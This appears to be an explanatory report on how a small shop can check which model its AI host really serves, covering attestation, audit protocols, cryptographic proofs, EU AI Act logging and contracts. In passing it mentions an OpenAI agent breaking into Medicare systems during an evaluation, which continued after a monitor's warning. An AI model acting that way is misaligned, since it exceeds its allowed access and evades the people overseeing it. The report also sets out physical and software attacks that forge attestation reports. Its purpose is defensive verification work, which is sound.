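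The design allows few telemetry hooks. Apple left out remote access and general-purpose logging, and a server can send out only log entries and metrics whose types were specified and reviewed in advance. This protects users, because a hook that copies conversations would be visible in the published software, but it also makes faults harder to investigate. When Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, privacy rules limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. Under Apple's rules, they could have read none. A shop using an attested host would have to do its own recording at its end of the connection.

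### What the measurement leaves out

An attestation covers only what happens inside the protected part. If a gateway adds two lines to Robin's prompt before it gets there, the attested software will answer the altered prompt and sign the answer. The failure that made Grok post antisemitic replies in July 2025 came from code upstream of the bot, so a TEE around the model alone could have produced valid attestations for all 16 hours. The shop can prevent such tampering by encrypting its requests directly to the protected part, so that nobody in between can read or change them. Robin's customers still have to trust the shop, because their browsers connect to the shop's website and not to the TEE.

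Attestation only partly protects against routing errors. If a router sends a request to a server with different software or weights, the reply will come with the wrong measurement or no valid signature, and the customer can reject it. Attestation can't prevent the error, and it doesn't help a customer whose software skips the check.

A measurement also doesn't show whether the software works well. The code that sometimes dropped the most probable token from Claude's replies would have had a valid measurement. An attested engine with Ollama's repetition penalty would still do worse at mathematics, although the shop could look up the exact version and read its defaults.

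The customer also has to trust the chip's maker, which issues the certificates. Someone who obtained the maker's signing keys could certify a fake chip. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) survey proof systems and their overhead in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. They cite this dependence as a reason to prefer cryptographic proofs, though they grant that TEEs are fast.

The last gap is physical access to the machine, which matters most when the host is the party under suspicion. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on TEEs, each using a device attached to the server's memory. Battering RAM used parts costing about $50 and affected protected memory on Intel and AMD processors. WireTap extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine. TEE.fail did the same on newer machines with DDR5 memory, for less than $1,000. With such a key, an operator can sign reports for software that never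 ran in a TEE, and those reports will pass every check in the five steps. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

That answer is reasonable for a bank that worries about a hacker in someone else's data centre, but it doesn't help a shop that suspects the data centre's owner. The shop would do better with a host that rents its machines from a large cloud company, because the host would then need the cloud company's help to attach anything to a server.

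Some attacks need only software. In January 2026, researchers at the German security institute CISPA published one called StackWarp, which lets someone who controls an AMD server interfere with programs in its protected part. AMD rated the flaw as low severity and issued updates. Attestation reports include the version of the processor's internal software, so the shop can refuse servers that lack the fix, but it has to keep its list of acceptable versions up to date.

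### Commit first, answer questions later

A host without TEEs can still let customers check its computation through a commit-and-audit protocol. The host runs the model as usual, saves intermediate results and sends the customer a hash of them with each reply. The customer later picks some replies, and the host has to reveal the intermediate results for those replies. It can't substitute different results, because they would not match the hash.

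LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* is a protocol for checking the computation of models with published weights. Before any conversation, the customer prepares a verification key from the public files. With each reply, the host sends a receipt that commits it to the prompt, settings, random choices, number of tokens and intermediate results. When the customer asks about particular tokens, the host reveals the intermediate results from the corresponding layers, and the customer checks them on an ordinary processor.

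The customer can do this cheaply because of a trick by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a large matrix of weights W by a list of numbers x to get y = Wx. To check y without repeating the multiplication, the customer chooses a secret random list r and computes rᵀW once, in advance. For every later x it then needs only to test whether

(rᵀW)x = rᵀy

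Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x is (5, 6), so the correct y = Wx is (17, 39). With r = (2, 1), the customer has stored rᵀW = (5, 8) and checks that (rᵀW)x equals rᵀy. Both are 73, so y passes. If the host claims (17, 40), rᵀy is 74 and the claim fails. The list r must stay secret, because a host that knew it could claim (18, 37), which is wrong but also gives 73. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 67 million steps and the check takes about 16,000.

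CommitLLM can check these multiplications almost exactly, but it can check the attention step, in which the model weighs up earlier tokens, only approximately. Graphics processors round the attention arithmetic differently from run to run, so the protocol accepts small differences. In tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, more than 99.8% of the values were within one step of the expected value on an 8-bit scale, and the largest difference was nine steps. A tolerance wide enough for honest rounding also lets a dishonest host make small changes without being detected. A routine audit also checks only some of the results that the model carries over from earlier tokens, though the customer can ask for all of them to be checked.

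LambdaClass reports that saving the intermediate results slows generation by 12% to 14%. That figure excludes computing the commitment, which is more work and which the prototype currently does while the customer waits. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a routine audit of ten layers takes the customer about 1.3 milliseconds per token, so checking one of Robin's 86-token replies would take about a tenth of a second. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, whose researchers developed the protocol with LambdaClass, lists measurements on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. According to the project's documentation, however, the corrected attention check has been measured only on the two small models.

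### How many replies to check

Suppose 5% of a host's replies come from the wrong model, and the shop checks 60 replies at random. The chance that all 60 come from the right model is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the shop has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong reply. If only 1% are wrong, that chance falls to about 45%.

An audit of the computation detects a reply from the wrong weights whenever the customer checks that reply, even if the text is identical to what the approved model would have written. Tests of the text alone need larger samples, because many replies from a substituted model look normal.

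The host must not know in advance which replies will be checked. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends ordinary-looking requests, waits for the replies, and only then identifies itself and asks for a proof. By then the host has committed to the scores behind each choice of token, which take up about a kilobyte per token. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) similarly makes the host commit to a summary of the model's internal activity before the host learns what the check will be. This commitment slows the service by 18.5% when it handles one request at a time, but by at most 2.1% when it handles 32 together.

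Some protocols check a sample of the computation within a reply, as well as a sample of replies. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the host opens only the values on a path through the network. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the host needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the whole computation, and the customer needed 12.44 milliseconds to check the opened part. zkLLM, an older system that proves every step, needed 388.3 seconds for the same model. However, the newer protocol does not check values off the path, and the host must send about 3.4 megabytes, including some of the weights.

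Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, calculate how likely a partial proof is to catch a fault. They cut the computation of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into 163 chunks, commit to the values at every boundary, and prove the first chunk, the last chunk and three random ones. If exactly one of the other 161 chunks is wrong, the sample includes it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. It would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of catching it. A host that wants to save money is easier to catch because it has to skip a lot of work. If 80 of the 161 chunks are wrong, the three random chunks include at least one of them 87.5% of the time.

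Lim and Yong also show why the random choice of chunks to check has to come from outside the host. A dishonest host can cheat if the choice is derived from its commitment, a common shortcut that avoids exchanging messages. It can alter the commitment slightly, see which chunks are selected, and repeat until the bad chunk isn't among them. With the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. The auditor should therefore record one commitment per request and only then supply a random number.

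Their large-model run was a demonstration, far from a usable service. The proof took 1,259 seconds. By their figures, the integer version of the model took about 13 hours to run the computation the proof covered, which had room for only eight tokens of text.

The *Maverick* protocol avoids sampling by having the customer's computer check the server's matrix multiplications as the reply arrives. According to *Maverick* (2026), the server only has to run the model. For Llama 4, whose weights are about 400 gigabytes, the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes. That would suit a business with a spare computer better than a customer on a phone.

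### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host show that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The developer of a closed model could use one to prove that a model with a particular commitment produced a given reply from a given prompt, while keeping the weights private. No chip maker has to vouch for the result, and the customer can check the proof years later.

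To make a proof of computation, the host first converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, since floating-point results depend on how the hardware rounds. It then writes the computation as a huge set of equations and shows that the intermediate results satisfy them all. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the host uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs and proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

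The matrix multiplications are long sums, and many systems prove them with the sumcheck protocol. For example, let g(a, b) = 2a + 3b + ab, which takes the values 0, 2, 3 and 6 when a and b are each 0 or 1. Suppose the host claims that these values add up to 11. The exchange goes like this.

1. The host adds up over b only and sends the formula 5a + 3. The customer puts in a = 0 and a = 1, gets 3 + 8 = 11, and accepts the formula for now.
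2. The customer picks a random value, a = 4. The formula gives 23, so the host must now show that g(4, b) adds up to 23 over b = 0 and b = 1.
3. The host sends 8 + 7b. The customer gets 8 + 15 = 23, and picks b = 5, for which the formula gives 43.
4. The customer computes g(4, 5) directly. It is 8 + 15 + 20 = 43, so the claim stands.

A host that claimed 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 6a + 3. At a = 4 this gives 27 instead of the correct 23, so the host would have to send another false formula, and the direct calculation at the end would expose it. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the host avoids detection only if the customer picks the crossing point. Real systems make this very unlikely by choosing from an enormous range of numbers. A sum of 2ⁿ terms needs only n rounds. In a real proof, the final value comes from the commitment to the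 weights, so the customer doesn't need the weights themselves.

Checking a proof is easy for the customer, but producing one takes the host a great deal of computation. Xia and colleagues explain that the host has to account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more memory than the model. The host also has to do the arithmetic with larger numbers than AI chips are built for. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and zkLLM needed 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *TOPLOC*, which describes another checking method, multiplied the 803 seconds by 2,000 tokens to get an estimate of 18 days for one reply, and *DiFR* repeats it. That estimate assumes a new proof for every token, which is unnecessary because one pass over the finished reply gives the scores at every position. The 803 seconds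 already covered 2,048 tokens.

### Two provers from late 2026

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype it built with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it proved replies from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. One H100 graphics processor handled about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The developer also has to commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. On average, the proofs took 72 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

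The higher speed comes from proving many requests together. *Maverick* reports that a single request takes 58.8 seconds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic measured the higher speed on batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens, which works out at about nine seconds each.

FlashProve's default proof shows only that one token is the model's highest-scoring continuation of the text before it. An optional policy checks every token of a reply, but allows tokens that were not the top choice. Neither checks the random sampling that most chat products use, and a host that cut a reply short could still prove the part it sent. Anthropic warns that the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the weights (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026). The company used the proof assistant Lean to show that the protocol is sound, but that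 result doesn't cover the fast program that most people would use to check proofs.

A host can't add these proofs to its usual engine. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point version of the model, none matched the integer version's top choice at every position. This is consistent with the disagreement rate Solberg cites, 6.8% of positions on one set of texts. At that rate, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than one time in a thousand. So the host has to serve the integer version, and anyone who tested the ordinary version has to repeat the tests.

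Solberg's own system, Sable, handles smaller models but proves more of each reply. Its proofs cover every token, where the reply stops, and random sampling from a seed that the customer helps choose. On one graphics processor, it proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, and it has handled texts of 16,384 tokens. A proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The integer version chose the same top token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, but on two newer Qwen models it scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

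Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model because the system is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal closed weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. The comparison with FlashProve comes from the developer of a competing system. The results compared use different models and text lengths, and no independent group has yet run both systems on the same task.

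*Beyond Training* (2026), which appeared shortly before both, still classed such proofs as needing research. The table compares them with the other approaches.

| | What a successful check shows | Who has to cooperate | Measured overhead | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelwrap in a TEE | The measured software is running and can load only the committed weights | Host and chip maker | Loading takes about 80% longer | Kimi K2 (554 GB) |
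| CommitLLM | The opened parts of a reply fit the committed weights and settings, approximately for attention | Host, which must keep records | 12–14% during generation, plus the commitment | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters (corrected check: 8 billion) |
| Sable | Every token follows from the integer model, the prompt and the seed | Host, which must serve the integer model | 41–50 times the running time | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 32 billion |
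| FlashProve | By default, one token is the integer model's top choice | Whoever holds the weights, and the host | 72–94 times the graphics-processor time | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion |

None of these methods works if the host refuses to take part, in which case the shop can only test the replies. The proofs also require the shop to know the whole input, so it can't check them if the developer places a secret safety prompt ahead of Robin's instructions. Attestation handles this case better because the measured software can include the secret prompt, and an auditor can read it for the shop.

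The price of proofs may no longer be the main obstacle for a business as small as the shop. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If each of Robin's 10,000 monthly conversations fits in one proof, proving all of them would cost $640 and take one graphics processor nearly 11 days. The shop could instead pick 60 conversations at the end of the month and have only those proved, which would take about an hour and a half and cost less than $4. This would work because the shop already has the replies, so the host can't change them, and the host can repeat each computation exactly with a fixed seed. But the host would have to run the integer model for every customer all month, and the shop would first have to find out whether that version of Robin promises refunds.

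## What laws, audits and contracts require

A host that saves money by swapping models has no reason to offer attestation or proofs of computation unless a law or a contract obliges it. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. It requires logs and documents from some companies, but doesn't oblige anyone to provide a configuration hash.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They don't apply to Robin, which answers questions about kettles. But they would apply if the shop opened a branch in Dublin and built a second assistant, on the same rented model, to rank job applicants there. Under the Act, the shop would be both the provider, because it puts the system into service under its own name, and the deployer, because it uses the system, while the host would be only a supplier.

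| Article | Who must act | Duty | Applies to the hiring assistant from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, report problems, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
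| 72 | Provider | Monitor the system after release, following a written plan | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Union postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems covered by EU product law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

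Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when incident reporting begins, and the Omnibus did not change that date. The reporting and monitoring duties probably have little effect yet, because the provisions the EU postponed include those that define a high-risk system.

According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use, and notice substantial modifications, which are unplanned changes that affect the system's compliance or purpose. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those fields include the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result, but not the model version.

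Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control, as datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep them for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period.

Providers have a good deal of freedom in writing the monitoring plan. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the Omnibus replaced a planned binding template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027. A provider could include a daily hash comparison in its plan or leave it out.

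A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and within 15 days of learning of the incident, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. Serious incidents include deaths and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring assistant that began to reject women after a model swap could qualify. The European Commission published a draft form for these reports in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In a case outside the Act, OpenAI took 29 days to email Services Australia after documenting the Medicare break-in.

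### Why a hash would still help

None of these articles requires a configuration hash. Annex IV of the Act requires a system's technical documentation to include the versions of relevant software and a description of changes over the system's lifetime. A list of version names would satisfy that. The shop could record "shop-model" in good faith while the host reassigned that name to different weights.

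A manifest could nevertheless help show whether a system's design has changed, which the Omnibus has made more important legally. If a high-risk system was already in service when the new duties start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Suppose the shop launches its hiring assistant in November 2027. A signed manifest from that month would let an inspector in 2029 see which components had changed. The inspector would still have to judge whether the changes were significant, as a new model presumably would be and a corrected spelling mistake would not.

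### Logs that the host holds

Suppose the hiring assistant ranks an applicant last in March 2028. She complains in May and asks which model assessed her. The shop has kept everything the Act requires: the time, her application, her score, the model it requested and the model name that came back. The host supplied that name, so it doesn't show which model ran.

The host's serving logs might show it, but the shop doesn't control them, so it has no duty to keep them. The host has no duty to keep them under Articles 19 and 26 either, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring assistant. The shop may have complied with both articles and still be unable to answer her.

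Article 25 partly remedies this. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty doesn't cover free, open-source tools, so the developers of vLLM wouldn't have to sign an agreement with the shop, but the host that runs vLLM commercially would.

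The article doesn't specify which logs the agreement must cover. If the shop asks only for general documentation, it may satisfy the article but still have no right to the record the applicant needs.

### What regulators can demand

Regulators can get much more than customers can. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as Grok's did. A national authority would supervise the shop's hiring assistant, because it runs on another company's model.

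The AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works, and keep any data needed for an investigation. It can also inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and appoint outside auditors. If a company refuses, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These powers could have helped in a case like Grok's in July 2025, when outsiders had no way to compare the published prompts with the ones in use. But an order to keep logs can't recover those the company has already deleted.

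Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under Article 101 it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With enough access, its experts might be able to hash weights that customers cannot see. They would then know what the developer had supplied, but not which copy an independent host had used to answer a particular applicant.

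California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers changes to models more directly than it covers logs. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A few altered lines in a system prompt would hardly count as a substantial modification, so the law wouldn't have required notice of the change to Grok in May 2025. Large developers must also describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire an auditor.

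### A survey of what providers already offer

Lawmakers could require more if the technology were ready. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control a model in use. It rates 15 "currently deployable", including token counts, identity checks on accounts, output filters, rate limits and procedures for suspending access. Of the other five, two are within two or three years of use, two need research, and one, monitoring energy use per request, is speculative.

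"Currently deployable" means that at least one major provider sells a product that could serve as a basis for the mechanism, whether or not the product would satisfy a regulator. For example, three of the providers produce reports on model evaluations, so Ansari counts this mechanism as deployable. None of them signs the results cryptographically, and a reader has to trust whoever ran the evaluation.

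The ratings also assume that whoever runs the model cooperates. To test that assumption, Ansari considers adversaries in four roles (developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model) at three levels of capability, the highest of which represents a state. The deployer is the party that serves the model, such as Robin's host. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. Nine are adequate against a deployer at the lowest level of capability, two at the middle level and none at the highest. Seventeen are inadequate against a state that serves the model itself, mainly because it can run the model on its own machines, away from the commercial platform's logs and filters. The other three (attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits) give partial protection.

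*Beyond Training* rates two mechanisms, attestation and signed tool calls, as adequate against a deployer of moderate capability. The rating for signatures is too generous for a customer in the shop's position. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning so that their own servers can recognise them when a customer sends them back. This stops a customer from altering the reasoning unnoticed, but it doesn't show the customer which model produced it, because the company under suspicion holds the signing key. *Beyond Training* notes that proof for outsiders would need a stronger form of signing, which nobody has deployed.

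Ansari based the ratings on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, most of which were saved on 22 May 2026, and surveyed Amazon less thoroughly than the others. Attestation gets only the second-best rating because none of the four offered it through its model API. Tinfoil and Apple, which the survey leaves out, already run attested services.

Ansari assigned all 20 ratings, and a second person repeated seven of them, chosen at random. They agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

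κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the share of matching ratings and c is the share expected by chance. Here a is 5/7 and c is about 0.39, so κ is 0.53. A version that gives partial credit for near misses yields 0.74, the figure in the paper's summary. With only seven ratings, one more disagreement would have changed either figure a lot. The ratings are best read as one informed person's judgement, though the absence of any strong defence against a state doesn't depend on fine distinctions between them.

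### What a contract can add

The shop can write most of what it needs into its contract with the host without waiting for a law. The table compares possible terms with what *Beyond Training* and the research on OpenAI's fingerprints found in the large providers' public offers.

| Term | What the shop could ask for | Example from a large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | A week's warning before any component in the manifest changes | OpenAI emails customers before it retires a model |
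| Fixed version | Agreed digests of the weights, chat template and serving software | OpenAI offers dated model names |
| Access to logs | A record of the model and software that answered each numbered request | Google can copy requests and replies for some models to a customer's own database |
| Inspection | A visit by an independent auditor, with access to servers and logs | Anthropic publishes certificates from audits of its security and management |
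| Attested service | The right to refuse any reply without a valid attestation | None of the four offers this through its model API |
| Response to a mismatch | A deadline for an explanation, compensation and the right to leave | Anthropic explains when it may restrict or suspend a customer |

The public offers are less useful in practice than they look in the table. Advance notice of a model's retirement doesn't help when the company changes something behind the same name, and dozens of different fingerprints appeared under OpenAI's dated model names within two months. Google's copying works for other developers' models only if the customer sends its requests to a regional address. The resulting record is also Google's own account of what happened.

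An audit certificate can mislead in a similar way. The standards that Anthropic cites, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, concern whether a company has suitable controls and follows them. An auditor might confirm that every prompt change needs a second person's approval, a control that could have mattered at xAI in May 2025, but wouldn't learn from this which weights answered the shop's request at 14:02. If the shop wants that checked, it has to name the digest in the contract and give the auditor the right to measure it on the running server.

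Several providers already offer location as a contract term. Anthropic lets customers restrict processing to the United States, and Google lets them choose among regions. The available records show where a service accepted and routed a request, but not where the chip that processed it was located.

The last row shows an imbalance. The provider has a written procedure for a customer who breaks the rules, but *Beyond Training* describes no comparable procedure for a provider that serves the wrong model. That may be partly because the paper's purpose was to find ways to govern the use of AI, not to identify customers' rights. Large customers also negotiate private terms. Small customers usually have to accept the standard contract, and their best option may be to choose a host that offers attestation to everyone.

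The shop should also keep its own copies of manifests and test results. OpenAI announced that its Evals platform, where customers stored and ran tests, would become read-only on 31 October 2026 and close a month later. A customer who left its only copy of an approval test there would have no earlier results to compare with later replies.

### Telemetry and privacy

The main objection to keeping more records is that they expose the private information of people who use the system. The records can include an applicant's work history, or the illnesses and debts that customers mention even to a shop. An intruder or a curious employee can read everything in the log. *Beyond Training* argues that if regulators could monitor individual requests, the arrangement would resemble surveillance of communications more than financial reporting. Whether existing privacy laws allow such monitoring is unsettled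 and varies between countries.

Some providers therefore let customers limit what they store. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but approved customers can have their content left out of these logs or choose zero data retention. Google keeps its standard monitoring logs for 90 days, and those for certain powerful models for 60. The companies keep these logs to catch misuse, but an investigator might still want them to help prove a substitution. These periods are all shorter than the six months in the AI Act. If the shop chose zero retention and kept no copy itself, neither the shop nor its provider would still have the text from March when the applicant complained in May.

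One compromise is to keep only metadata, such as the time, the request number and the digests of the components. This can show which model answered, but not what it wrote. Metadata can also compromise privacy. For example, a record that someone contacted a debt helpline every night for a week reveals a lot about them, even if the conversations aren't kept.

Deleting all records after a short time limits the damage from a leak, but investigations often start late. OpenAI took 54 days to document its agent's break-in at Medicare. If it had deleted its evaluation records after 30 days, it would probably never have found the case. A company can exempt records that a monitor has flagged, but nothing had flagged that run.

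The host could also keep a hash of each conversation, made with a secret random value, while the shop keeps the text. That would settle a dispute about what the assistant wrote without the host storing readable conversations. However, nobody can search hashes for signs of discrimination, or recover the text from them if the shop deletes or loses it.

For the hiring assistant, the best compromise would be for the host to keep metadata and hashes for six months, and for the shop to keep the text for the same period, with access limited to the people who handle complaints. The shop would still hold sensitive files, but it needs them to answer the applicant.

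Attestation could reduce the loss of privacy when conversations are checked. Protected software could examine a conversation and report only that it had broken a rule, without letting the host read it. *Beyond Training* notes that attested systems can in principle protect privacy this way, but that no legal framework yet exists for requiring it.

### Who acts on a mismatch

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. A changed digest doesn't automatically trigger this duty, because it may have an innocent explanation. But a check is useful only if somebody responds to it, so the deployer has to decide in advance what it will do when a digest changes and it doesn't yet know whether anyone is in danger.

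Many companies haven't made that decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the Omnibus moved the dates, warns that teams present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, a stated trigger, an escalation route, and a record of what happened. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* also criticises logs that record only technical events such as tool calls, model versions and errors, arguing that many serious failures arise from confusion over responsibility and poor human oversight. The Hugging Face attack supports this, because OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after a monitor's warning, and a log of tool calls wouldn't show who made that decision or why.

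The right response depends on the kind of mismatch. If a reply lacks a valid attestation, the shop's software can reject it automatically. If the host reports a new digest, the manager on duty could turn off Robin's refund tool, ask the host for an explanation within a working day, and have the 500 test conversations rerun. If a statistical test of replies flags the host, the shop should repeat the test before acting. At API-TAIL's worst false-alarm rate of 6.9%, two independent tests would both flag an honest host about 0.5% of the time. But an honest host with an unusual setting might fail every test, so even after two flags the shop should question the host before accusing it.

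The contract should state what happens if the host can't answer those questions. Otherwise a dishonest host could delete its logs and leave the shop to prove a substitution without them. The shop could ask for a term that treats missing records as a confirmed mismatch, with a fixed refund and the right to leave without notice. Honest hosts sometimes lose logs too, so they would probably charge more to accept this term, or limit the refund.

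Both companies also need a named contact, so that a warning doesn't sit unread in a public inbox as OpenAI's to Services Australia did.
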